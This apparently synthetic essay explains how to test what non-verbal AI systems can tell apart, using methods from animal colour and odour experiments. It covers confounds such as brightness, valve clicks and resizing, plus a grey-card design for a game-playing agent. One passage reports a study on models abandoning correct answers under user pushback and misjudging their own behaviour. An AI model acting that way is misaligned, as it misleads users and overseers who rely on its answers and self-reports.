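# Testing what a non-verbal AI system can distinguish, using the methods of animal colour and odour experiments

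## What a discrimination test is and when an AI system needs one

A discrimination test checks whether a subject can tell two things apart. The experimenter presents both and sees whether the subject's behaviour differs. Psychologists developed such tests for animals and infants, who cannot describe what they perceive. The same reasoning applies to an AI system that cannot answer questions, such as one that plays a game or predicts the shape of a protein.

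In a simple discrimination trial, a tammar wallaby, a small relative of the kangaroo, stands in front of two glowing panels, one reddish and one grey. If it pushes the reddish panel, it hears a beep and gets a food pellet. If it pushes the grey one, the lights go out for a few seconds. Then another pair appears, with the sides shuffled. In trials of this kind, reported in *Dichromatic Colour Vision in Wallabies as Characterised by Three Behavioural Paradigms* (Ebeling and Hemmi, 2014), three wallabies picked the reddish light over the grey in 87% of 566 choices.

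Each light is a *stimulus*, which is anything the experimenter presents and can control the properties of. The reddish light is the *rewarded stimulus* and the grey light is the *unrewarded stimulus*. The trial is a *forced choice*, meaning the subject must pick one of the stimuli shown, so guessing gives a known average score, called the *chance level*. With two panels the chance level is 50%, and 87% over 566 choices is far too high to be luck.

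*Discrimination* means responding differently to two stimuli because of a difference between them, and most of the experimenter's work is showing that this difference caused the response. If the food had always come from the left panel, a colour-blind wallaby could have scored 100%. If the reddish light had always been brighter, the animal could have chosen by brightness. A *confound* is an unintended difference like these that could produce the response by itself. Ebeling and Hemmi randomised the sides, with the rewarded light in the same place no more than three times in a row, and varied the brightness so that it gave no consistent clue. Karl von Frisch had earlier controlled for brightness in honeybee experiments by placing the trained colour among many greys. *Dim-light colour vision in the facultatively nocturnal Asian giant honeybee, Apis dorsata* uses a slightly modified version of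 his design. An existing preference for one colour can also mislead experimenters, so *Brain morphology correlates of learning and cognitive flexibility in a fish species* rewarded half the guppies for choosing yellow and the other half for choosing red.

### Four questions that are easy to run together

"Can it tell them apart?" can mean at least four different questions, and the answer for the same subject can depend on which one is meant.

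1. Do the two stimuli differ physically?
2. Does the difference survive into the system, or does the eye, camera or input format discard it?
3. Can the difference govern behaviour, given suitable training?
4. Does it govern behaviour already, without training?

A light meter can show whether the light from two lamps differs physically, and a file comparison can show whether two digital images do. Neither shows whether an animal or AI system registers the difference. Ebeling and Hemmi tested whether a wallaby could tell white light from light of a single wavelength, about 485 nanometres, which most people would see as blue-green. The wallaby consistently failed. Wallabies have two types of colour receptor, and the rest of the visual system receives colour only as the ratio between their responses. Both lights produce the same ratio, so once brightness is no longer a clue, training can't teach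 the wallaby to tell them apart.

AI systems have the same kind of blind spots, and we can sometimes find them just by reading the design documents. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) describes a game-playing agent of the same name, trained on 40,000 hours of gameplay video. The agent receives one frame at a time, shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels, and outputs gamepad commands. If two moments in a game differ only in the direction a ball is travelling, and the still frames match, the agent cannot respond to the difference. The developers also randomly altered the hue and brightness of frames during training, which should push the agent towards ignoring modest colour changes even though its input still contains them.

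V-JEPA, a video model from Meta, learns by predicting hidden parts of videos. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) showed it pairs of clips that matched except for one impossible event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. They took the model's prediction error as its response and called it "surprise". With no training on the task, the model's error was higher for the impossible clip in 98% of pairs on the IntPhys benchmark, while untrained networks scored near chance. The response therefore seemed to depend on whether the events were physically possible.

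A later experiment on the successor model, V-JEPA2, complicates that reading. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) used rendered clips of a ball dropping towards either a solid platform or an opening, then either stopping at platform height or falling on. Stopping is physically possible only on the platform, and falling on is possible only through the opening. The model's average error was higher for stopping in both settings, so it tracked what the ball did, whether or not physics allowed it. The researchers also trained an *internal classifier*, a simple classifier that tries to read a distinction from a network's activations. It sorted possible from impossible clips in another benchmark with 58% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. The model's activations therefore carried weak information about the distinction, even though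 its error followed something else. These results don't overturn the 98% score, which came from a different model and different clips, but they show that a good score on one set of pairs doesn't establish which difference produced it. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) raises a related worry that error rising in an irrelevant part of a clip can look like discrimination of the event.

Testing whether a system can learn to use a difference between stimuli requires a different experiment from testing whether it already does. *The Challenge of Illusory Perception of Animals* contrasts training procedures with spontaneous choice, where the animal takes what it prefers. In one spontaneous test, lemurs got some food whichever portion they chose, and the review gives fading motivation as the reason for their null result. Training avoids that problem by rewarding only the correct choice, but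 it also changes a neural network's weights. If the layers that process the input change, the trained copy may preserve a difference that the original discarded, so a pass would show only what the copy can distinguish. To test the original, an experimenter has to freeze those layers or do without training.

### Systems that cannot answer, and answers that mislead

A *non-verbal system* is an AI system with no language output, or none that bears on what it can distinguish. One example is NitroGen, which outputs only button presses and joystick positions. Magne and colleagues adapted its architecture from a robot model and removed the language encoder. Many robot controllers accept typed instructions but return only movements, so they can follow an instruction but can't answer a question about what the camera picked up. Image and video encoders turn pictures into lists of numbers for other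 programs to use. A protein-structure predictor takes a sequence of amino acids and returns coordinates. None of these systems can answer a question about whether two inputs look different to it, so the only evidence is what happens to its output or internal activity when the input changes.

Even when a system can talk, asking it what it can distinguish is less reliable than it seems. Vision-language models take in images and reply in text, and *VLMs Need Words* (2026) cites findings that such a model can answer a question about a picture wrongly even though the information needed for the right answer is recoverable from its internal activity. In the paper's own experiments, the gap between the recoverable information and the model's answers was much larger for things that have no name. The answers therefore understate the information the model took in, most of all for things that are hard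 to put into words, which are the things someone studying fine visual differences would want to test.

Self-description was no more reliable in a broader test. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve language models to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. The predictions correlated with the measured behaviour at 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, so the models seemed to rely on a general picture of AI assistants. Frontier models were no more accurate about themselves. Because the study tested conduct, it is only indirect evidence about perception.

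*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports, however, that models can describe their own states accurately, but not consistently. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for privileged self-access as mixed, and any such capacity as narrow and dependent on the experimental set-up. A talking model's answer is still useful as a response to score, like an animal's push on a panel, but it has no special authority about what the model can distinguish.

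### The case for borrowing from animal research

Several researchers have argued that AI evaluation should adopt the practices of animal psychology, mostly with language models in mind. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, base their case on two opposite mistakes, one of which is to deny a subject an ability it has. Early studies concluded that dogs cannot keep track of hidden objects, because they failed to find a treat that an experimenter had moved inside a container and left out of view. Later work found that the container distracted them, and other tasks suggest that dogs do have the ability. Voudouris and colleagues see a parallel in language models that make mistakes in sums with large numbers. The models receive text in chunks called tokens, which can split long numbers awkwardly, and grouping the digits from right to left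 greatly improves the results.

The opposite mistake is to credit an animal or AI system with an ability it lacks, as people did with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. Voudouris and colleagues give some image recognition as another example, since networks that perform as well as people on ordinary photographs can fail badly after changes no person would notice.

Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, turn the argument into five principles. An earlier review draft of *Position* spells them out:

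- Design controls as an adversary of your own hypothesis would.
- Check that the result survives changes of stimulus.
- Study how the subject fails as well as how often.
- Keep claims about behaviour apart from claims about mechanism.
- Meet the subject where it is, with a task it is equipped to attempt.

The draft illustrates its advice with animal experiments. Chimpanzees in a 1967 study learned to pick the picture that matched a sample and got more than 90% right, but controls showed that they had memorised 17 separate rules of the form "after this sample, choose that". Pigeons on a similar task memorised when the set held 24 pictures, but shifted to a general rule with sets of up to 768. Either strategy can produce a high score, and only testing with new stimuli shows which one the animal is using. Such testing seems at least as important for a neural network, which can memorise an enormous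 amount.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, made a similar case in her 2025 NeurIPS keynote. The written version, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, has six principles that overlap heavily with those of Rane and colleagues, and it also warns about experimenters' own tendency to anthropomorphise. Her best example is a 2007 experiment in which babies watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down. Nearly all then reached for the helper. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climber bounced at the top only in the helping scene. When it bounced in both scenes, the preference vanished. The original researcher replied with new experiments, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference. Mitchell complains that AI research seldom goes through such rounds of challenge and replication,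 and that the field moves on once someone reports a score.

The main objection is that machines are too unlike animals for these methods to work on them. In their draft, Rane and colleagues discuss this objection as it applies to language models, which consume vast amounts of data and depend on language as no animal does. They reply that animal researchers already study extremely diverse creatures and have found methods that work across them, but they concede that the results may be less interesting than they hope.

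That reply is only partly convincing. Bees and chimpanzees share an evolutionary history and a need to eat, and a game-playing network has neither. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) makes the general point that a test valid for one kind of subject may be invalid for another. For example, a dog given a written intelligence test would score nothing, in part because it cannot read. But the core inference of a discrimination test requires very little similarity between subjects. If a system's outputs differ reliably when one property of the input changes and everything else stays fixed, the system has taken in information about that property, whatever it is made of. Similarity matters more for further interpretations, such as treating prediction error as surprise or a failure as blindness, which need new support each time the kind of subject changes.

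### An AI system as a laboratory subject

Some of the differences between AI systems and animals make AI systems easier to test. Ebeling and Hemmi worked at night for two years with three wallabies, and had to run one test with a single animal after a thunderstorm damaged their monitor. In *The Absolute Threshold of Colour Vision in the Horse*, a horse called Rex lost interest as the light dimmed and afterwards chose at random even in bright light. Another, Rosett, began to favour the right-hand door. Neither recovered, so the experimenters dropped both from further testing. An experimenter with access to an AI system's weights can save a copy before testing and restore it after each trial, so that no trial affects the next. The experimenter can run a million trials on the same copy if the computing budget allows, and can also record every internal activation or switch off parts of the system.

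The inconveniences of testing AI systems are easier to overlook. Many networks are deterministic, so an identical input always produces an identical output. Repeating one trial a thousand times then yields only one observation, and the experimenter has to vary the stimuli instead, by changing position, background or lighting in ways that should not matter. Copies of a network don't count as additional subjects either. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) describes 100 "virtual participants" that judged pairs of charts, but all of them were the same trained model and only the charts differed. For a claim about a type of system, the closest equivalent to another animal is a network trained again from a different random start. Garrido and colleagues did something like this when they compared five trained networks with twenty untrained ones.

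An AI system also has no hunger, so food can't motivate it as it does a wallaby. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, "reward" is a number that the training procedure uses to adjust the weights. Giving that number to a system whose weights are frozen usually changes nothing. The experimenter must either train the system on the task or find a response it already makes. But the experimenter doesn't have to worry about hunger fading during a session, as it can with a wallaby.

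No standard protocol for testing non-verbal AI systems in this way seems to be in general use. The closest is probably *Psychlab* (Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, 2018), a simulated testing room built at DeepMind inside a video game, where an agent looks at a screen and earns a reward of 1 for each correct trial. The agents did not understand language, so the researchers taught them each task by reward, and they compared this directly with the training of laboratory monkeys. They also repeated a warning from that work. Monkeys may train for months on a task that a person learns from a sentence of instruction, and such long training can itself change how the subject perceives the stimuli.

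Psychlab is built for agents that learn by reward, which leaves out most encoders and scientific predictors. Other parts of the method have developed separately, including the surprise experiments on video models. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) treats models that talk as observers and shows them controlled patterns, as a vision scientist would. The chart study measures thresholds, the smallest differences a subject reliably picks up. *Examining Reject Relations in Stimulus Equivalence Simulations* (2025) trains network agents on choice tasks from behavioural psychology, and *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) proposes measuring perception as a general way to study what networks represent. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) write that a psychology of artificial agents does not yet exist. For now, anyone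 who wants to test a non-verbal system has to assemble the method from these studies and the animal experiments behind them.

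## Making two stimuli differ in one respect only

Two cards of different colours nearly always differ in brightness too, and researchers have worked since the 1880s on separating colour from brightness. Their methods carry over to AI systems quite well, but each rests on an assumption that the experimenter has to check again for a new kind of subject.

### Why colour is tangled up with brightness

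A photoreceptor, a light-sensitive cell in the eye, absorbs some wavelengths more readily than others. Once it has absorbed a particle of light, though, its electrical response is the same whatever the wavelength was. Kelber, Vorobyev and Osorio (2003), in *Animal colour vision*, write the signal as the number of particles caught:

Q = ∫ I(λ) R(λ) dλ

Here I(λ) is the amount of light arriving at wavelength λ, and R(λ) is the receptor's sensitivity at that wavelength. The receptor reduces the whole spectrum to one number, Q. If a receptor is four times as sensitive to a certain green as to a certain red, it responds identically to the green light and to a red light four times as intense. An animal with only one type of receptor, such as the common octopus, is colour-blind because an experimenter can always make two lights indistinguishable to it by adjusting their intensities.

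Animals with two or more types of receptor, from most mammals with two to mantis shrimps with twelve or more, can compare the receptors' signals. The ratio between two receptors' signals stays much the same when the light dims, so it can be used to tell a change in colour from a change in brightness. Kelber and colleagues therefore define colour vision as the ability to discriminate two lights of different spectral composition whatever their relative intensity.

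That definition is demanding, since no experimenter can try every intensity. The classic methods are all ways of avoiding the full search.

Digital images have the same problem. A colour image stores three numbers for each pixel, for red, green and blue. A network that merged them into a single weighted sum at its first layer would be colour-blind in the same way as an octopus, but could still score well on a careless colour test.

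### Lubbock's water fleas

*On the Sense of Color among some of the Lower Animals*, published in 1883 by the English naturalist John Lubbock, described a way round the problem that required no knowledge of the animal's eye. Lubbock tested *Daphnia*, or water fleas, which usually gather where there is most light. Merejkowski had argued that small crustaceans respond only to the amount of light, not to its colour.

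Lubbock put 50 water fleas in a trough and covered half of it with a yellow solution. The solution looks yellow because it absorbs violet and blue light. It adds no light, so the light beneath it was weaker than in the open half at some wavelengths and stronger at none. Every half hour he counted the animals on each side and then moved the cover to the other half. Over 100 counts he found 3,096 animals under the yellow and 1,904 in the open. When he used an opaque cover instead, the preference reversed, with 2,048 under the cover and 2,952 in the open.

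This is a good design because, in the equation above, lowering I(λ) or leaving it unchanged at every wavelength cannot raise Q for any receptor, whatever its sensitivity curve. An animal that simply swam towards more light would have chosen the open water.

But water fleas don't always prefer more light. In direct sun, Lubbock counted 447 in the shade and only 53 in the open. They may have chosen the yellow cover because it gave them a comfortable middle level of light, dimmer than the open water and brighter than the opaque cover. To check, he set three troughs side by side, with half of one under yellow, half of another slightly darkened, and half of the third slightly brightened by a mirror. The animals chose yellow over open water by 628 to 372, ordinary light over the darkened half by 630 to 370, and the mirror-lit half over ordinary light by 599 to 401. They preferred more light than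 the room provided, yet they still went to the yellow side, where there was less. A clear glass cover made practically no difference, so they weren't looking for shelter either.

An experimenter can do the same with an image encoder or a game-playing agent. Suppose some output grows as an image gets brighter. The experimenter first uses slightly darkened and slightly brightened copies to confirm this over the range being tested, then lowers the blue values and leaves red and green alone. This darkens the image, so if the output rises, overall brightness can't be the explanation. The method suits systems that the experimenter can't train, because it uses a response the system already has.

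However, a negative result is weak evidence that an animal can't see a colour. A water flea could see yellow and still swim to the white side because it prefers brighter light.

### Von Frisch's grey cards

Lubbock also made a good case that honeybees can associate a colour with food, but he didn't rule out brightness as the cue. Von Frisch ruled it out in 1914. He trained bees to feed from sugar solution on a blue card, then had them find the blue card among 30 shades of grey. To a colour-blind bee, the blue card would look like some shade of grey, and the bee would confuse it with the card of that shade. Von Frisch's bees told the blue card from every grey one. A test in which the subject has to pick out a trained colour from many greys is called a *grey-card test*.

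The test assumes, as Kelber and colleagues point out, that at least one grey produces a brightness signal similar enough to the colour's. The greys therefore have to cover a wide enough range, in steps smaller than the smallest brightness difference the animal can notice. Von Frisch had some reason to think his steps were small enough, because his bees couldn't learn to tell greys apart at all. A subject with sharper brightness vision would need a finer set. Even with a good set, passing may not show that an animal has colour vision, since fur seals, which probably have only one type of cone, have passed a grey-card test.

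Bees and birds don't usually learn brightness in these experiments. Mammals are harder to test, because their colour vision is often poor and they may prefer to use brightness. Many researchers failed to train cats and dogs to discriminate colours, and until the 1960s it wasn't certain that either could see them. A network trained by reward seems likely to behave more like a mammal than a bee, because training strengthens whatever predicts the reward and brightness is very easy to compute.

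### Matching brightness, or making it useless

One approach is to adjust the two colours until they are equally bright and then test whether the animal can still tell them apart. Early researchers matched the colours by human brightness, which doesn't work if the animal's eye weights wavelengths differently. Measuring the animal's own sensitivity is better, but Kelber and colleagues list several reasons why it can still fail. A goldfish's measured sensitivity depends on whether it has learned to prefer a coloured target to a dark one or the reverse. In bright light, the measured sensitivity may depend on colour signals, in which case a match based on it doesn't equalise brightness. Where several receptor types contribute to brightness and are scattered across the retina, a match that holds on average can fail at individual spots.

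AI researchers can easily repeat the original mistake. A common formula for converting colour images to grey weights red by 0.299, green by 0.587 and blue by 0.114 to imitate the human eye. It turns a red with pixel values (200, 50, 50) into grey 95. A network that weighted the three channels equally would give the red a value of 100 and the grey 95, so the "matched" pair would still differ in brightness. Reading the weights of the first layer doesn't solve this, because a typical first layer contains many filters that weight the channels differently, and no single filter measures brightness for the whole network.

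When experimenters can't remove all uncertainty about a subject, they can vary the stimuli enough to allow for it. Kelber and colleagues describe an experiment with cats, which the experimenters suspected of using a third type of receptor besides their two known cones. The cats had to tell a group of greens from a group of purples. The colours varied so widely that, on any reasonable estimate of the two cones' sensitivities, a cat using only those cones would have confused at least some greens with some purples. The cats succeeded, which suggested that they used a third receptor type, but the experiment couldn't show whether this was another cone or the rods, which serve vision in dim light.

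Making brightness an unreliable cue takes less knowledge than matching it. In *The Absolute Threshold of Colour Vision in the Horse*, horses chose between blue cards of five brightnesses and green cards of seven. The researchers calculated how much light each card would deliver to the horse's long-wavelength cone and to its rods, then paired the cards so that the rewarded one was brighter than its partner as often as it was darker.

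The way the researchers paired the cards mattered as much as the number of shades. The greens were generally brighter, and by the published figures a blue card delivered more light to the long-wavelength cone in only 9 of the 35 possible pairs. If the researchers had paired the cards at random, a colour-blind horse that always chose the darker card would have picked blue 74% of the time, enough to meet the 70% criterion they used in dim light. When they checked the results afterwards, they found that the blue card was the darker one in 52% of the correct choices made by Chap, the best-performing horse.

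The experiment also relies on horses not judging brightness with their second cone alone, which responds best to short wavelengths. In the same figures, that cone receives more light from the blue card in 34 of the 35 pairs, so a horse using only that cone could have passed. The assumption that horses don't do this is plausible, but these cards couldn't test it. A grey-card test with a wide enough range of greys avoids the problem, because for any single receptor some grey matches the colour.

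Another way to make brightness an unreliable clue is to break each stimulus into patches that vary randomly in lightness, as in the dotted plates opticians use to test for colour-blindness. Kelber and colleagues describe chicks that learned to find food in paper containers printed with such patterns.

### What the experimenter can't see

These controls all deal with a confound that the experimenter already suspects, but people overlooked one involving quinine. Bee researchers use quinine solution to punish wrong choices because bees dislike the taste. To a person, a drop of it looks the same as a drop of water or of the sugar solution used as a reward. But quinine absorbs ultraviolet light, which bees can see, and it also fluoresces. A bee might therefore avoid the wrong choice by the look of the drop, without learning anything about the patterns in the test.

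Brebner, Loconsole and colleagues (2024), in *Through an animal's eye*, found 22 recent papers that used quinine in visual learning tasks with bees, and none of them mentioned this. It is hard to say whether it spoiled any results. In earlier control experiments, bees did not learn to avoid targets marked by a drop of quinine. Brebner and colleagues suggest that the background in those experiments may have absorbed ultraviolet, as quinine does, and so hidden the drop. Bees might still see it against a background that reflects ultraviolet. Only two of the 22 papers reported both the ultraviolet in the lighting and the reflectance of the background. Another four probably hid the liquid from view in tubes or drilled holes, but for most of the rest, nobody can now work out what the bees saw.

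The error could also be in either direction. If the drops are present during the test, a bee may pass the test by spotting them. If the experimenter trains with the drops and then removes them for the test, the change may disturb the bee and make it fail.

Computer screens cause similar trouble. Manufacturers choose a screen's three primary colours to suit human eyes, so a photograph on a screen may not have the right colours for a bee. An ordinary monitor refreshes only 60 times a second, but honeybees can detect flicker at up to about 200 times a second.

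Brebner and colleagues recommend measuring the stimulus with an instrument instead of trusting one's eyes. For an AI system, the equivalent is inspecting the numbers that enter the network, not the picture on the screen. Image files can contain a hidden cue comparable to quinine. A picture with a transparent background looks plain white in most viewers, but its transparent pixels can hold any colour values. Software that discards the transparency information passes these hidden colours to the network. If the rewarded pictures came from one drawing program and the unrewarded ones from another, the network may be using the hidden colours to distinguish them.

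### Smells and clicking valves

An odour has a strength as well as a quality, and the two are as hard to separate as brightness and colour. *Distinct Age-Specific Effects on Olfactory Associative Learning in C57BL/6 Substrains* used two odours, limonene and isoamyl acetate, diluted to the same vapour level of 15.2 parts per million. This makes their concentrations equal, but one may still smell stronger to a mouse, just as two equally powerful lamps can look different in brightness.

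Caglayan, Stumpenhorst and Winter (2021), in *Learning Set Formation and Reversal Learning in Mice*, balanced their odours instead of equalising them, so that each odour was rewarded for some mice and unrewarded for others. This was adequate for their purpose of measuring how learning improves from one pair of odours to the next. It wouldn't show that mice can tell two odours apart by quality, because each mouse could still have learned to lick for the stronger smell. Varying both concentrations from trial to trial, as the horse researchers varied brightness, would remove that clue.

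Odours diluted to make a task harder still need to be strong enough for the animal to detect. In *An increase in neural stem cells and olfactory bulb adult neurogenesis*, Bragado Alonso, Reinert and colleagues (2019) trained mice to distinguish mixtures of two mirror-image forms of the alcohol octanol, and the mice reached about 95% accuracy. When the researchers diluted the mixtures tenfold, accuracy fell to 66% in ordinary mice and 72% in mice with extra new neurons in the smell-processing part of the brain. The researchers chose a dilution that mice can still detect. With a weaker one, they couldn't have known whether the mice were confusing the odours or smelling nothing.

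The apparatus can add clues too. Most of these experiments use an olfactometer, a machine that blows air through bottles of odorant and switches between them with valves. The valves click, and a mouse that learns which valve clicks before a reward doesn't need to smell anything. The airflow or the delay may also differ between bottles. To prevent mice from using these clues, Erskine, Bus and colleagues (2019), in *AutonoMouse*, delivered each odour through changing combinations of valves. For example, 20 millilitres a minute might come from one valve and 80 from another, and the valves and proportions would change on the next trial. The total stayed at 100, while the clicks and any irregularities in flow varied. *Multimodal learning of pheromone locations* used a simpler version, with two valves for each odour.

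An extra valve can equalise timing. The tubes in Caglayan and colleagues' machine differed in length, so an odour from a nearer bottle would have reached the mouse sooner. The researchers let each odour fill its tube before a final valve released it at a fixed moment. They had also accustomed the mice to the valves' clicks by running the valves without odour.

Contamination is harder to rule out. If a trace of one odour lingers in a tube, the mouse may be telling the tubes apart instead of the odours. Erskine and colleagues tested for this after training by moving the bottles to different places in the machine. Nine mice scored 79% before the move and 78% after it. When the researchers switched to valves the mice had never encountered with those odours, scores on the first pair of odours fell from 83% to 77%, which was not a significant change. Each mouse did only 12 trials before the switch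 and 12 after, so the test could have missed a small effect of the old valves. But 77% is far above the 50% expected by chance, and the mice could not have reached it using what they had learned about the old valves.

Neither change would reveal an impurity, because the impurity is present whenever the odour is. This matters most for very similar substances such as the two octanols, where a trace of something else could be easier to smell than the intended difference. The obvious check is to repeat the test with a bottle from a different batch or supplier.

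For their last control, Erskine and colleagues left everything running but diverted the odour to the exhaust before it reached the mouse. Performance dropped to chance. This control is useful because it tests for clues nobody has thought of, as long as they don't travel in the diverted air.

### When everything else can't stay the same

Some properties, such as number, the standard example, can't be isolated by holding the others fixed. If a picture contains n dots, each of area a, the dots cover a total area A = n × a. A picture with more dots therefore has a larger total area if the experimenter keeps dot size constant, or smaller dots if the experimenter keeps total area constant. The subject can use either difference to get the right answer without any sense of number.

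Elizabeth Brannon and Herbert Terrace met this problem in 2000 while testing whether macaque monkeys can judge how many items a picture contains. According to *Position*, they first fixed the relative area, saw that the monkeys could now use the size of the items to answer, and added a condition in which size varied more or less at random. They eventually used seven sets of pictures, each ruling out a different way of succeeding without judging number.

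Deleting one amino acid from a protein sequence to see whether a structure predictor responds also shortens the sequence and shifts the position of every later amino acid. Replacing the amino acid keeps the length and positions the same, but the replacement will differ from the original in size, charge or some other respect. Testing several different replacements is therefore better than testing one.

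### Checking that the difference reaches the network

With an AI system, the experimenter should first check that the two stimuli still differ when they reach the network. Software usually resizes, rounds or recodes stimuli before the network receives them. If this removes the difference, the experiment cannot test whether the network can distinguish the original stimuli.

Resizing is the most common reason that two stimuli differ in ways the experimenter did not intend. When software shrinks a game screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels to 256 by 256, the size of NitroGen's input, it divides the width by 7.5 and the height by about 4.2. An object that moves two pixels sideways on the screen moves about a quarter of a pixel in the network's input. Because the width shrinks more than the height, turning an oblong on its side changes its proportions in the input as well as its orientation.

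Shrinking an image can erase a fine pattern, such as a checkerboard of single black and white pixels. If software reduces the checkerboard to a quarter of its width and height by averaging each block of 16 pixels, the result is a uniform mid-grey, identical to a plain grey card. If it keeps only every fourth pixel along each row and column, the result is solid black or solid white.

Rounding, or *quantisation*, removes small differences in value. An ordinary image file has 256 levels per channel, so two shades a third of a level apart usually become the same number. A robot that stores a joint's angle in 256 steps over a full circle can't register a change much smaller than 1.4 degrees.

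Tokenisation, the chunking of text that causes language models to make mistakes on long sums, is a more complicated case. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, explain that a language model may receive a common number such as 100 or 99 as one indivisible symbol. The symbol still identifies the number, so no information is lost, but the model has to learn which digits the symbol stands for.

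Other encodings lose information. Some image models replace each patch of a picture with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, and two patches that get the same entry are identical from then on. A protein predictor that accepts only the 20 standard amino acid letters gives the same output whether or not an amino acid in the protein is chemically modified, because the sequence is spelled the same either way.

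To check how two stimuli differ, an experimenter can run both through the system's real input software, save the arrays of numbers that enter the first layer, and subtract one from the other. If every entry in the result is zero, the system can't discriminate the pair. If the arrays differ where they should match, the software has introduced a confound. Checking the whole set is worthwhile because the effect of resizing depends on where an object falls on the pixel grid. A non-zero result shows only that the test is possible, since later layers may discard the difference.

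### Confounds in AI inputs

Most of the animal confounds have a digital counterpart.

Pixel statistics such as average brightness, contrast and the amount of fine detail are possible confounds, as brightness is in the colour experiments. The experimenter can control them as the horse researchers controlled brightness, by varying them widely and giving the rewarded stimulus the higher value as often as the lower.

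Compression traces, like contamination in an olfactometer, can add an unintended difference between stimuli. The JPEG format processes an image in small square blocks and often leaves faint edges between them. If the rewarded pictures were saved as JPEGs and the others weren't, a network can learn to tell them apart by these edges. All the pictures need the same compression history from the start, because converting them to a lossless format afterwards doesn't remove traces already in the pixels.

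**File length** usually makes no difference to an image model, which never receives the file. It can matter a great deal for systems that take in raw bytes, sound or sequences. Software often pads short inputs with zeros to a standard length, and the number of zeros then reveals the original length.

An AI system, like an animal, can use background or position to tell two stimuli apart. If all the photographs of one object come from the same room, the system can recognise the room instead of the object. The experimenter should also show each stimulus equally often in each place, so that position doesn't reveal which stimulus it is. Lubbock moved his covers from side to side for the same reason.

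**Frame timing** matters for any system with a memory. If one stimulus takes longer to load and appears three frames later, the agent can learn to tell the two apart by the delay, as a mouse could if one odour travelled through a longer tube. The solution, as in the olfactometer, is to load both stimuli first and then reveal them at a time that doesn't depend on their identity.

No such list will be complete, so the diverted-odour control is worth copying. The experimenter keeps the files, loading times and rewards the same, but replaces both stimuli with the same blank at the last step before the network. A trained system should fall to chance. If it doesn't, it is using some cue other than the stimulus. The blank also removes any compression traces or odd backgrounds in the pictures, so this control can't detect whether the system relies on them. As a second check, the experimenter can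 train a small classifier on the suspected confounds alone, such as average brightness and contrast, and see whether it can predict which stimulus earns the reward.

### A grey-card set for a game-playing agent

Suppose an agent receives game frames shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels, and the experimenter wants to know whether it can tell blue from grey. In each trial the agent faces a wall with one blue card and one grey card, and walks to one of them. The blue has pixel values of 60 for red, 100 for green and 180 for blue. A grey has the same value in all three channels.

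Von Frisch had to hope that one of his greys matched, but here the experimenter can be sure of it. If a colour-blind agent reduces each pixel to a single signal that never falls when a channel rises, the blue card's signal must lie between those of grey 60 and grey 180, because every channel of the card is between 60 and 180. Some grey in that range therefore matches the card to within one level, whatever rule the agent uses. The set needs every grey from 60 to 180, and some on either side to allow for changes in the blue card's own brightness.

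| What varies | Range to cover | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Level of the grey card | Every whole level from 30 to 230 | Includes a match for any colour-blind rule, with room on both sides |
| Brightness of the blue card | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 times the basic values | The agent can't rely on one remembered brightness |
| Surface of both cards | Random patches, up to 10% lighter or darker | Blurs exact pixel values |
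| Side | Blue on the left in half the trials with each grey | Walking to one side scores 50% |
| Place on the wall | Shifts of up to 60 screen pixels each way | Shrinking blends the edges differently from place to place |
| Size of each card | 150 to 450 screen pixels wide, chosen separately | Size gives no clue, and the smallest card is still 20 pixels wide in the input |
| Brightness of the wall | Grey levels from 30 to 230 | Contrast with the wall gives no clue |
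| Delay before the cards appear | 30 to 90 frames, with both cards in the same frame | Timing gives no clue |

The experimenter should measure all these values in the frames that reach the network, because the game's lighting may tint or darken the cards. Every frame should also go through the same compression, or through none.

An average score over the whole set would be misleading. An agent that used only the red channel, and always chose the card with less red, would correctly choose the blue card over every grey above about 60. That is roughly 85% of the greys, so it would score about 85% without comparing channels. But it would choose wrongly nearly every time the grey was much darker than 60. The experimenter therefore has to score narrow bands of grey separately, at each brightness of the blue card, and pass the agent only if it beats chance in every band. With 201 greys and five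 brightnesses there are 1,005 combinations, which would take months to test with a horse but is a modest job for a simulated agent.

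## Getting an answer from a subject that cannot speak

Once two stimuli differ in only one respect, the experimenter needs something the subject does differently for each. Animal researchers mostly use five methods. They train the animal to choose between two stimuli, or to act for one and hold back for the other. They watch which stimulus it prefers without training. They repeat one stimulus until the animal loses interest, then see whether a new one revives it. Or they teach the animal to report whether two stimuli match. All five methods can show that an animal tells two stimuli apart, but a failure to find a difference means something different in each.

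### Choosing between two stimuli

*Upregulation of Neurotrophic Factors Selectively in Frontal Cortex* describes a typical trained choice. Rats that had gone 23.5 hours without water entered a four-armed maze and chose between two odours, one of which led to water. Each rat had 20 trials a day, and the researchers considered the task learned when a rat chose correctly in at least 8 of the day's last 10 trials. Another group received water at random, regardless of odour, so they experienced the same smells and handling but had nothing to learn.

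The result is positive if the animal picks the rewarded stimulus more often than chance while its position and other irrelevant properties vary. The 8-out-of-10 rule is a fairly lenient standard. A rat that guesses will meet it on about 5% of days and has roughly a one in three chance of meeting it at least once in a week. The rule is a reasonable way to decide when to stop training, but a claim about discrimination needs further trials.

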